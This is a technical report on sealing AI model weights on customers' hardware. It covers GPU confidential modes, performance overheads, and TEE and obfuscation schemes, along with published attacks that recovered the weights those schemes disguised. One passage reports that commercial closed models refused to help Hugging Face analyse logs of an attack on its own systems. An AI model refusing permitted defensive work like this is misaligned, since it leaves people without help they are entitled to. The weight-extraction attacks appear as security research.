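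Closed firmware also limited the analysis of the GPU's internals. Speakers at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2023 said that one security processor sets up confidential mode and handles attestation, but in NVIDIA's patents, a different processor does both. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right. They argue that this doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But developers can't inspect the code they would be trusting on either processor.

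The GPU's protections also depend on the CVM, which holds the weights before they reach the GPU and shares the keys that encrypt the connection between the two. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the CVM effectively defeats the GPU's confidential mode. An attacker who forged the GPU's attestation would also defeat it, because the CVM could then send the weights to a device that lacks these protections.

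### Disguising plaintext weights with CloakLM

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues built at the Georgia Institute of Technology and published in June 2026, is designed to make weights harder to interpret if they are in plaintext in HBM. The researchers claim that someone with physical access could recover plaintext weights from HBM by hardware probing, even in confidential mode. They infer this from HBM being unencrypted and did not probe any hardware. They also don't address how difficult it would be to open the package.

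Inference software normally stores a model in long, orderly stretches of memory, so someone with a raw copy of the memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM defends against this by loading the layers in random order and scattering the model across the GPU's memory in 2 MB pages, which it can reshuffle later. The GPU keeps a map from the addresses a program uses to the physical pages, so the model still runs normally. CloakLM also fills the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data out.

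Jain and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA L40S cards, which lack confidential mode. They assumed an attacker who already knew the model's architecture. They copied the GPU's memory using a known software attack and tried different orderings of the pieces until the model produced a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they reconstructed up to 11 GB of a Llama model without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 MB with it.

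The PCIe attack was tested on traffic emulated in software, without recording hardware. It rebuilt a small image classifier that was about 90% accurate. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier is a much smaller target than a language model.

Jain and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in text generation when they reshuffled once every 1,500 steps, and more frequent shuffling slowed the model in proportion. Each shuffle took between 1.6 and 3 seconds, depending on the model and the number of GPUs. The extra PCIe traffic added 9.1 seconds to loading an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to loading a 30-billion-parameter one. They report no tests in confidential mode, where encryption changes how fast data can move over PCIe, so these figures may not apply there.

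The security result is less convincing than the overhead figures. Jain and colleagues say that reconstructing the model should take more effort than training an equivalent one, but they tested only one search method, for eight hours. Each 2 MB page still holds about a million readable weights at two bytes each. An attacker who found a better way to put the pages in order, perhaps from statistical patterns in the weights, would have the model. They also concede that CloakLM fails against anyone who can read the map of pages. The GPU has to store that map where it can read it, so an attacker who can read all of the GPU's memory might find it.

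CloakLM also can't protect a sealed model by itself, because it relies on the server's operating system and hypervisor being trustworthy, and in the hospital's case the recipient controls both. Jain and colleagues present it as an addition to confidential computing. The CVM would keep the administrators out, and the scattered layout would further hinder someone who had managed to probe the HBM. Nobody has tested it against such an attack, and it might add weeks or very little.

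## How much speed does confidential computing cost?

On a well-configured Blackwell server, confidential mode slows a large model by about 1 to 3%. With standard serving software, the loss can reach 30 to 40%. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, which fits the evidence that the GPU does not encrypt its own memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from data entering and leaving the GPU, namely commands, small copies and traffic to other GPUs.

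The most detailed figures come from Asad and Grunseid's benchmark, which used one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same disks and GPUs, once with confidential mode and the CVM's protection on, and once with both off.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-weight model | About 1.5% |
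| Eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| One GPU, stock software | About 35 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 10 to 13% |

The training figure is the extra time per step. The others show how much throughput fell, where throughput is the number of tokens (word fragments) the server generates per second across all requests. Training in 8-bit arithmetic took 24% longer, but this matters to the hospital only if the developer lets it fine-tune the model.

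Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits from small reported slowdowns, although they also publish the large ones. They did not measure how long attestation or CVM startup takes. The four-GPU and eight-GPU figures are medians of five runs per setting, but many of the other multi-GPU results are single runs that can be off by about two percentage points.

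### The charge for each command

A language model generates text in decode steps, each a full pass through the model that produces one token per request. During a step, the CPU sends the GPU a series of commands, each of which starts one computation. In confidential mode, these commands travel over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid timed a single command at 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 microseconds with it on, an increase of about 12 microseconds.

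They then wrote a small program that imitates a decode step with 181 commands. The step took 2.64 milliseconds with confidential mode off and 6.36 with it on, or 2.41 times as long. At 12 microseconds each, the 181 commands account for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added.

The paper does not break down the other 1.5 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to the commands, which would mean each one adds about 20 microseconds. That is possible, since they call 12 microseconds a minimum and measured about 31 when all eight GPUs were in one protected area. The step also copies its result back to the processor, but waiting for that copy took only 5.3 microseconds in a smaller version of the test.

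Sending fewer commands reduces the slowdown. NVIDIA's software can record a series of commands as a "CUDA graph", which the GPU replays when it receives a single command. When Asad and Grunseid captured the whole step in one graph, it took 2.50 milliseconds with confidential mode off and 2.59 with it on, so the slowdown fell from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Real serving software rarely captures a whole step. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, splits the recording at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step. With a 9-billion-weight model and eight requests at once, its throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. This slowdown adds 2.28 milliseconds per step, almost exactly what the formula predicts for 185 commands at 12 microseconds each. The formula is still only a rough guide, because it accounts for only 60% of the slowdown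 in the test program. The added time per step is fixed, so it matters less when the server handles more requests in each step.

### Waiting for small copies

After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the processor. Inference servers normally start the next step while this copy is under way. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid found that an 8-billion-weight model lost 34 to 39% of its throughput when run with an unmodified version of SGLang, another open-source inference server.

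Moving the copy to a separate thread fixed most of this, because the main program could keep running. With that change and related patches, a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU lost a median of 1.2% of its speed across ten combinations of input and output length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

Yin and Wang also attribute the slowdown to blocked copies, but they disagree with the other team about the delay from sending commands. In their tests on a B300, sending commands one by one slowed the model equally with confidential mode on and off. They traced almost all of a 26% speed loss in vLLM to 1,138 small copies to the GPU, which took about 1.4 milliseconds each instead of 0.03. The two teams used different models and loads, so each could be right about its own server.

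In Yin and Wang's tests, a vLLM server processed 4,522 tokens per second without confidential mode and 3,550 with it. Turning off overlapped scheduling, which takes one setting, raised the confidential speed to 4,104. A patch of about 30 lines did better under heavy load. Their figures show the patched server running at 92% of its speed without confidential mode, which closes about half the gap between the two modes, not up to 92% of it as they say.

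For a sealed model, the developer would have to make either change, because the serving software is part of the approved image.

### Traffic between GPUs

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also slows a model spread over several Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that large copies between GPUs ran 11 to 18% slower, and that short messages took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They report a 10% loss of speed for the operation in which GPUs add up their partial results, but the speeds they list for it fall from 185 to 156 GB per second, which is a 16% loss.

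The slowdown depends on how the developer divides the model among GPUs. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share the arithmetic within each layer and must combine their results each time. Using four GPUs instead of eight for the 229-billion-weight model halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput. A developer therefore has a reason not to spread a sealed model over more GPUs than it needs.

The hospital's work, summarising long patient files, is close to the worst case. Reading the input causes heavy traffic between GPUs, and the resulting delay is a small share of the total time only if the answer is long. With inputs of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

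Asad and Grunseid also tested longer inputs with 256-token answers. The 229-billion-weight model, whose attention layers were split across GPUs (tensor parallelism), lost 9% at 4,000 input tokens and 14.5% at 32,000. A 397-billion-weight model whose attention layers were not split lost 11% at the shorter length and only 2% at the longer one. These runs had some optimisations switched off, which inflated the losses. The models and the number of GPUs also differed, so the layout may not explain all of the difference. Still, a developer whose customer will mostly summarise long documents should test the layout that doesn't split attention layers.

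### Figures from NVIDIA and others

NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal in its own 2026 tests. Its table, for a 397-billion-weight model on B300 GPUs with a patched SGLang, shows throughput losses from 1.0 to 7.5%. Losses were at most 3.6% with inputs of 8,192 tokens, and all larger losses came with inputs of 1,024 tokens. These results are broadly consistent with Asad and Grunseid's, but the advertised 98% is near the top of the range.

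Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, another confidential-computing company, measured a wider range of losses on a single B300, from 1.1% when requests arrived slowly to 27.6% for one model under load with default settings. A hospital whose staff send a few requests a minute might not notice the difference. Most of these measurements were single runs because the team had limited time with the hardware. The same kind of workload lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300, although the versions of vLLM differed. A faster GPU finishes its arithmetic sooner, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step.

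Mozilla's Anonym unit, which does not make the hardware, found higher losses than NVIDIA. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a rented H100 and reported throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the measure used in the other studies, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. In confidential mode, the larger model stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 in normal mode. The researchers did no detailed profiling, so better software might have avoided some of the slowdown.

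Earlier tests on Hopper had suggested a smaller slowdown. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported speed losses on an H100 of 6.9% for an 8-billion-weight model, 4.6% for a 14-billion-weight model and none for a 70-billion-weight model. On an H200, the losses were 8.8%, 6.2% and 2.3%. The wait for the first token grew by up to 26%. Phala employees led this study too.

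The 70-billion-weight result doesn't show that confidential mode adds no delay to large models running at full speed. That model produced about 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, while the 14-billion-weight model produced 70. It was 28 times slower with only five times the weights, so its setup was probably inefficient. When a model runs that slowly, the fixed delays from confidential mode are a very small share of the total time.

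In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured a 4 to 8% loss of speed on an H100 running a model with 7 billion weights. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200. Chrapek and colleagues, who had hardware and funding from Intel, also ran models on Intel processors without a GPU, and found that TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10% on a single processor. At cloud rental prices, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a processor TEE for small batches. A small sealed model may therefore not need a GPU if the customer has few requests.

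### Loading the weights

The weights have to cross the encrypted connection to the GPU each time the model starts. Suppose the hospital's model takes up 400 GB, split evenly over eight GPUs. Each GPU receives 50 GB, which takes about five seconds at the roughly 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for large transfers. Without confidential mode, it would take about one second.

The estimate assumes that all eight GPUs load at once. Asad and Grunseid say the encryption uses one processor core per GPU and can scale across GPUs, but they don't report testing eight at once. They also give a speed of 3.5 GB per second, at which the transfer would take 14 seconds. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB per second on a B300, so five seconds seems closer than 14.

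The real delay will be longer, because the CVM must first read and decrypt the files. A disk that reads 5 GB per second takes 80 seconds to read 400 GB. One processor core can decrypt about 14 GB per second at most, according to Asad and Grunseid, so decryption adds up to half a minute unless the software spreads it over several cores. The key broker's checks add more time.

Poor loading software can add more delay than any of this. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model onto one GPU with vLLM's default loader. At that rate, 50 GB per GPU would take almost four minutes. Their own loader, which prepares several encrypted channels in advance and uses them in parallel, took 8.4 seconds. They don't report a loading time with confidential mode off, so it's unclear how much of the 287 seconds the mode caused.

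A hospital that leaves the server running rarely has these slowdowns, as long as the model fits in GPU memory. Otherwise, the software has to keep moving weights over the slow connection while the model runs. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that the throughput of a 132 GB model on an 80 GB H100 fell by up to 88.2% in confidential mode.

Switching between models has a similar effect. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 among three models. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher with confidential mode off, which means that turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. A hospital that uses several sealed models every day would do better to give each its own GPUs.

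### Costs that throughput figures leave out

Confidential mode makes a slow server harder to diagnose because it disables NVIDIA's tools for tracing work on the GPU. Some timers also stop working properly, and Asad and Grunseid note that these timers can return negative durations. Inference software uses them to choose the fastest version of a calculation, so it may choose a slower one. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands, but a developer's key-release policy should reject a GPU in that mode. If the hospital reports a slow server, the developer will probably have to reproduce the problem on its own hardware.

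The recipient also needs hardware that supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's supported Blackwell products include the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300, and each needs a processor that can run a CVM. Older GPUs such as the A100 have no confidential mode. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of one H100 at about $30,000, so replacing otherwise adequate GPUs could cost the hospital far more than a small loss of speed would.

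Confidential mode further slows models too big for one server, because it blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second normally. They add that encrypting the network traffic could reduce speed by up to another 90%.

Within one server, the remaining hardware overhead is modest. Confidential mode reserves 700 MB of each B200's memory of about 183 GB, and Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use. Wang and colleagues advise starting with 15 to 25% spare capacity on a single H100 and adjusting it after tests with real traffic.

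NVIDIA describes attestation as normally a one-time step at startup, so it normally adds no delay to individual requests. But staff have to keep the key broker running, because a server that restarts while the broker is down has to wait for its key. They also have to approve new measurements after updates and find out why a server has failed its checks. None of these studies includes an estimate of what that work costs. For a single hospital server, the staff time could easily cost more than a 3% loss of speed.

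## Can weights be protected on devices whose accelerators lack a confidential mode?

Current evidence suggests that weights on these devices can be protected only weakly. Phones, laptops and older servers often have a TEE in the processor, but the GPU or other accelerator that does the fast arithmetic sits outside it. A developer can run the whole model inside the TEE and accept slow answers, or split the work and give the accelerator only part of the model or a disguised version of it. Researchers have broken most of the split designs they tested, often obtaining a copy almost as accurate as the original.

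Suppose the hospital wants to run the sealed model on its doctors' laptops, or on an old server with A100 GPUs. Running the whole model inside the TEE can slow it by up to 50 times, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023). *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports a slowdown of 112 times. Much of this probably comes from giving up the GPU, since Chrapek and colleagues found that a TEE alone slows a server processor only slightly. A laptop enclave also has very little memory. But if the TEE sends plaintext weights to an ordinary GPU, the hospital's administrators can copy them from the GPU's memory.

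### Slalom hides the inputs

Many later designs build on Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019. A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by the weights, and simpler non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Slalom sends the multiplications to the GPU and keeps the non-linear steps in the TEE. To hide an input x from the GPU, the TEE adds a random mask r and later subtracts the mask's effect:

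W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

In a small example, the weight matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the input is x = (3, 5). Before the input arrives, the TEE picks a mask r = (6, 2) and computes Wr = (14, 12). It then sends x + r = (9, 7) to the GPU, which returns W(x + r) = (25, 30). The TEE subtracts (14, 12) to get (11, 18), which equals Wx. In practice, such systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so a mask used only once hides the input completely.

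The TEE also checks the GPU's work using Freivalds' check. The TEE secretly picks two numbers, say (1, 2), and combines the rows of W in those proportions in advance, which gives (4, 7). The GPU's answer of (25, 30) passes because 1×25 + 2×30 and 4×9 + 7×7 both equal 85. If the GPU had returned (26, 30), the first sum would be 86 and the TEE would reject the answer. The check takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication.

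None of this hides W, which the GPU needs in plaintext. Li, Ma and Yan (2026) point out in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* that Slalom therefore does not keep a private model confidential. On the hospital's own laptops, Slalom would protect the hospital's records, which the hospital can already read, but leave the developer's weights readable too.

### Keeping part of the model inside

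Later designs tried to keep the most revealing parts of a model in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues tested five of these designs on small image classifiers. Their attacker starts with a public model of the same architecture, copies in whatever weights are left outside the TEE, and trains the result on answers from the protected model, using less than 1% as many examples as the original training data. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack with the whole model inside the TEE, where the attacker sees no private weights.

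The table gives the stolen copy's accuracy for ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 images. It also gives the average accuracy across three classifiers and four datasets, as a multiple of the result when the whole model is in the TEE.

| Design | What stays in the TEE | Stolen copy's accuracy, ResNet18 | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
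| Serdab | First four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps, with the other weights disguised | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | All privately trained weights | 31.4% | 1.23 |
| Whole model in TEE | Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

ShadowNet did no better on average than leaving the model unprotected, and Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of its disguised weights. SOTER and ShadowNet partly succeeded in one case, roughly halving the stolen copy's accuracy for the AlexNet classifier on one dataset.

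Moving more of the model into the TEE helps, but it is hard to know how much is enough. When Zhang and colleagues shielded AlexNet's last layers, they had to run about 39% of the model's arithmetic in the TEE on two datasets, and all of it on the other two, to match the protection of running the whole model there. A developer would have to run the attacks on each new model to find the safe amount.

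Zhang and colleagues argue that splitting a model between the TEE and the GPU exposes private information because developers first train the whole model on private data, so every part has learned something private. Their own design, TEESlice, starts with a public model, which runs unchanged on the GPU. It adds small private slices, trains only those, and keeps them in the TEE. They say this matches the security of keeping the whole model in a TEE, although the stolen copies were still 23% more accurate on average than copies stolen under full TEE protection.

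TEESlice suits a developer who has adapted a public model for hospitals, but not one who has trained a frontier model from scratch, because almost all of that model's weights are private and little can be left outside the TEE. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a public model with small private additions, but puts only the additions most useful to a thief in the TEE. This saves time but again exposes some privately trained weights.

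### Disguising the weights

Other designs disguise all the large weight matrices before sending them to the GPU. TransLinkGuard (2024) does this by shuffling their columns. Swapping the columns of the earlier matrix W changes its rows to (1, 2) and (3, 1). Multiplying by the input (3, 5) now gives (13, 14), which is wrong. If the TEE also swaps the two numbers in the input, making it (5, 3), the answer is (11, 18) again. Real matrices have thousands of columns, so nobody could find the order by trying every possibility.

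*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains how this works in a language model. In the first part of each layer, the shuffles of the data and the weights cancel out, so the GPU can work without the TEE. Later in the layer, the TEE has to put the data into a new secret order. Someone watching the GPU could recover that order by comparing the data before and after, so the TEE first adds a random mask, as Slalom does.

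To remove a fresh mask, the TEE must compute the mask's effect, which takes as much work as the multiplication it was trying to avoid. Practical versions therefore prepare a small set of masks and blend them in new proportions each time, which makes the masks far less random than they look. Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and they report that the attack also works on models with 405 billion weights. Truly fresh masks would stop the attack, but they consider the time and memory required prohibitive.

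*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a broader weakness. Each column of a weight matrix can be pictured as an arrow. Shuffling changes the arrows' order and scaling changes their length, but neither changes their direction. Fine-tuning hardly changes their direction either, so an attacker can match the disguised columns to those of the public model the developer started from.

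They tested five disguises on four models, including BERT and GPT-2, with seven datasets. The recovery steps were over 98% accurate. The stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from outputs alone, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected model. To counter the attack, the researchers proposed ArrowCloak, which also changes the columns' directions by adding a hidden vector to them. Under the same attack, ArrowCloak leaked about 10% more than a model kept entirely inside the TEE.

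Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that ArrowCloak and several other disguises combine the same four operations: shuffling, scaling, changing a few entries, and adding a simple pattern. They then built a single attack against all four operations, which broke ArrowCloak, TransLinkGuard, LoRO, TSQP and NNSplitter. Stolen copies of models protected by ArrowCloak were right 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 91.1% when the model had no protection and 62.5% when the attacker did not have the disguised weights. LoRO's designers had advertised a running time only 1.49 times that of an unprotected model, but stolen copies of models it protected were right 90.6% of the time.

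Zhou and colleagues ran each accuracy test once, on models with at most 1.5 billion weights, but the results are so consistent that chance is unlikely to explain them. A more important limit is that their attack and the one in *Game of Arrows* both require the public model from which the developer started. A model trained from scratch has no public starting model, which should make it harder to attack this way. Saini and colleagues' attack doesn't require a public model, so a private starting point would not have protected the weights in TransLinkGuard.

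### Amulet's disguise, step by step

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, use a much heavier disguise. Shuffling keeps every column intact, whereas Amulet blends all the columns together, and all the rows. It also lets the GPU run the entire model without going back to the TEE between layers:

1. After the usual attestation and key release, the TEE decrypts the weights.
2. The TEE picks secret random matrices Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and replaces the first layer's weights W with Q₀⁻¹WQ₁, the second layer's with Q₁⁻¹WQ₂, and so on. It stores the results in ordinary memory.
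3. For each query, the TEE subtracts a fresh random mask T from the input X and multiplies by a fresh secret matrix P on the left and by Q₀ on the right. The GPU receives P(X − T)Q₀.
4. The GPU multiplies this by the disguised weights, so that Q₀ and Q₀⁻¹ cancel. It then adds a correction that the TEE prepared to undo T. The result is P(XW)Q₁, the right answer in a new disguise that fits the next layer.
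5. Non-linear steps act on each number separately, so they would give wrong results on blended data. Before each one, the GPU uses matrices prepared by the TEE to turn the blend into a shuffle of individual values, which it also expands and usually rescales at random. Afterwards, it restores the blend.
6. The TEE receives the disguised output, removes the last P and Q, and gives the user only the final answer.

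Mao and colleagues tested Amulet with seven image classifiers, BERT, and four sizes of GPT-2 on a laptop with Intel SGX and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model on the GPU, with the GPT-2 models near the lower end. It was eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE, but that comparison excludes the language models, which were too big for the enclave. Accuracy didn't change. The disguise makes models larger, and the largest image classifier grew from 223 to 677 MB.

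These speeds may not carry over to a chatbot. BERT and GPT-2 were tested on classifying the sentiment of a sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, while a chatbot needs a pass for each token it writes. Amulet needs fresh masks for every pass, and preparing them took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. If every token needed its own set, a 200-token answer would require almost two and a half minutes of preparation. The TEE can prepare masks in advance while the laptop is idle, but a doctor who used the model all day could run out of them.

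Mao and colleagues assume that the TEE is sound and leaks nothing through side channels. The attacker controls everything else, including the GPU and operating system, and can send any number of queries of their choice. Under these conditions, Mao and colleagues claim to prove that the disguised weights reveal no information about the real ones.

The proof doesn't support such a strong claim. According to the proof, any original matrix could have produced any given disguised matrix, using some pair of secret matrices. This isn't true of every original, because multiplying by invertible matrices never changes a matrix's rank (the number of its columns that are independent). Even if it were, the originals wouldn't all have to be equally likely. The disguise also leaks information about scale, since doubling every weight doubles every disguised weight. These leaks reveal far too little to rebuild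 a model, but they mean that Amulet's security, like ArrowCloak's, depends on how hard the disguise is to undo in practice.

### Which designs answer the attacks

Amulet addresses the specific weakness described in *Game of Arrows*, because blending the columns changes their directions. GroupCover, an earlier design, also blends columns, but *Game of Arrows* notes that it gives the TEE much more work. Zhou and colleagues tested neither design.

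As a fix, they propose a lighter form of blending in which each disguised column combines only a few original columns. Stolen copies were then on average no more accurate than copies made without the disguised weights, though in the worst case they were 1.31 times as accurate. They tested the fix only against their existing attack, which they didn't adapt to the new disguise, and they don't claim general security. ArrowCloak passed a similar test by its own designers but failed a year later.

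The fix is also slow in their prototype. Running one of BERT's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds, and the GPU was computing for only about 5 milliseconds of that time. The rest was spent on work inside the TEE and transfers to and from the GPU. Better software would reduce this overhead, but the computation would still have to return to the TEE within every block.

Newer designs keep appearing. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing disguises sacrifice either speed or security, and presents its own as both fast and secure. *MirageNet* (2026) also combines disguised weights with a TEE, and *SecureInfer* (2025) divides language models by how sensitive each part is. The attack studies above did not test the security of any of these three designs.

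For the hospital's laptops, the safest choice today is a model small enough to run entirely in the processor's TEE. A developer who starts from a public base model could also consider TEESlice, whose protection doesn't depend on disguising private weights. If the model is too large for the TEE and valuable enough to attract a capable thief, the developer should require GPUs with a confidential mode.

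## Who has built or offered sealed deployment, and what has been shown to work?

Several companies sell the parts of a sealed deployment, and Google offers its Gemini models on hardware in customers' own data centres. Most of the public evidence is about the key-release step, in which a broker withholds the key from altered software. None of these offers comes with a public test in which the hardware's owner tried to steal the weights.

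| Strength of evidence | Case | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | OML, an academic design for models that need permission for each use | Definitions of what such a model should do |
| Specification | NVIDIA's reference architecture and OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | Detailed designs that others can build from |
| Demonstration | Weight Custody Manifest | Tests on made-up evidence, and a hardware run that OPAQUE reports |
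| Product on offer | Corvex Secure Model Weights and Fortanix Confidential AI | Vendors' descriptions and, for Fortanix, one named developer |
| Deployment with named users | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Five named early customers, but little about how Google protects the weights |

### Why customers want the model on their premises

Much of the demand comes from organisations that can't send their data to an outside API. Kumar's *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum* names the public sector, healthcare and finance, where data residency rules (on where data may be stored and processed) have kept some customers from using Gemini. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that such customers have often had to build their own models or use open ones.

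If a customer only needs data residency, a developer can run its API in the required country instead of distributing a sealed model. Google does this in India, where it promises in-country processing for Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026). It also lets customers with stricter needs run Gemini entirely within their own infrastructure, without a connection to the public internet.

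葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a sovereign cloud as one where local law governs both storage and computing and foreign governments can't access the data. A sealed model only partly meets this standard. A European ministry running an American model would keep its data in the country but still depend on a foreign developer for the key and a foreign chip maker for the attestation.

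Some customers worry about what data a provider might keep. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Sealed deployment would address this concern if the sealed software sent nothing out.

Sealed deployment wouldn't help a customer whose problem is the model's refusals. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models refused when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to use them to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead. A sealed copy of one of the closed models would presumably have refused too.

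### OML: permission for every use

*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model format called OML, short for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Open access means that anyone can download the model and run it locally. Monetizable means that the owner can charge for each use, and can enforce payment afterwards, for instance by keeping a user's deposit. Loyal means that the model works properly only if the owner has given permission beforehand, which requires a check before the model answers.

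Suppose the hospital wants a summary of a patient file, x. It computes h(x), a short fingerprint of the file such as a hash, and sends that to the developer. The developer combines the fingerprint with its secret key, k, to make a permission token:

p = σ(h(x), k)

The hospital then gives the model the file and the token. If the token is valid, the output must be very close to the original model's. If the token is missing, or the developer issued it for a different file, the output must be useless. The check must add only a small fraction to the running time.

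If h is a hash, the file stays in the hospital, though the developer can see how many queries the hospital makes and when. The hospital also can't get tokens in advance, because each one depends on the input, so the scheme is awkward for a server with no internet connection.

Enforcement is difficult because Cheng and colleagues require the scheme to withstand someone who can see the whole OML file, including its parameters. In an ordinary program, that person could find the line that checks the token and delete it. One approach is to transform the weights so that they compute the right answer only with a valid token, but this is hard to do without slowing the model down or leaving a way to undo the transformation.

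A TEE offers another way to enforce the token check. The downloaded file contains only encrypted weights, and the measured software checks the token before it runs the model, so the hospital would lose access to the key if it deleted the check. The 1 to 3% slowdown on a well-configured Blackwell server would also fit the requirement that the check add little overhead.

But a TEE also depends on the hardware resisting physical attack, an assumption that isn't in the formal definition. Cheng and colleagues define the attacker as an algorithm with limited computing power, not as a person who owns the server and can attach probes to it. They also let the attacker obtain valid tokens for a number of chosen inputs, and count it as a break if the attacker can then build a separate model that performs about as well as the original. Distillation would therefore count as a break, and a TEE doesn't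 prevent it. OML is best read as a description of what a developer would want, and a TEE could provide part of it.

### The Weight Custody Manifest: rules that travel with the weights

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, released a more concrete design called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It is an open specification for deciding when a recipient's server may decrypt a model. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said it differs from most confidential AI because "WCM protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

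Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements and the hardware evidence the server must supply. The model's developer and the custodian who runs the key-release service both sign these conditions, so anyone reviewing the deployment can see which model and software they agreed on. The developer can also link the manifest to a separate signature that proves who published the weights.

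The exchange with the key broker follows the same steps as in NVIDIA's blueprint, but a valid signature on the manifest doesn't show that it is the agreed one. A dishonest recipient could write its own manifest, approve a modified image in it and sign it with its own keys. The broker therefore has to "pin" the agreed manifest, which means storing its identity in advance and accepting no other.

This leaves the developer to decide who the custodian should be. A hospital that ran the service on an ordinary server could bypass the policy by changing the pinned manifest. Any key broker that a recipient hosts on an ordinary server carries the same risk of bypass.

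OPAQUE has published an example that anyone can run. It creates, signs and pins a manifest, then makes two requests. In Siddique's run, the request with the approved measurement received the key. The other request used a different measurement to represent altered serving software, and it was refused with the explanation that the measurement wasn't on the accepted list.

The example shows little more than that the decision rule works. According to Pogorelec, the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, the attestation evidence is synthetic, and the key is a placeholder. Siddique himself says that the example does not load model weights or use a hardware enclave.

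The public test suite has 91 checks in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The checks cover the manifest's signatures, the release of the key, custody of the weights while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. The reference software passes all of them. Siddique calls this a self-test, not independent certification.

All 91 checks use invented evidence, and the processor reports trace back to made-up certificate authorities instead of Intel's or AMD's. The suite also skips cryptographic verification of the GPU, so a developer's broker that accepted a forged NVIDIA certificate could still pass every check. A developer has to test GPU verification on the hardware it plans to use.

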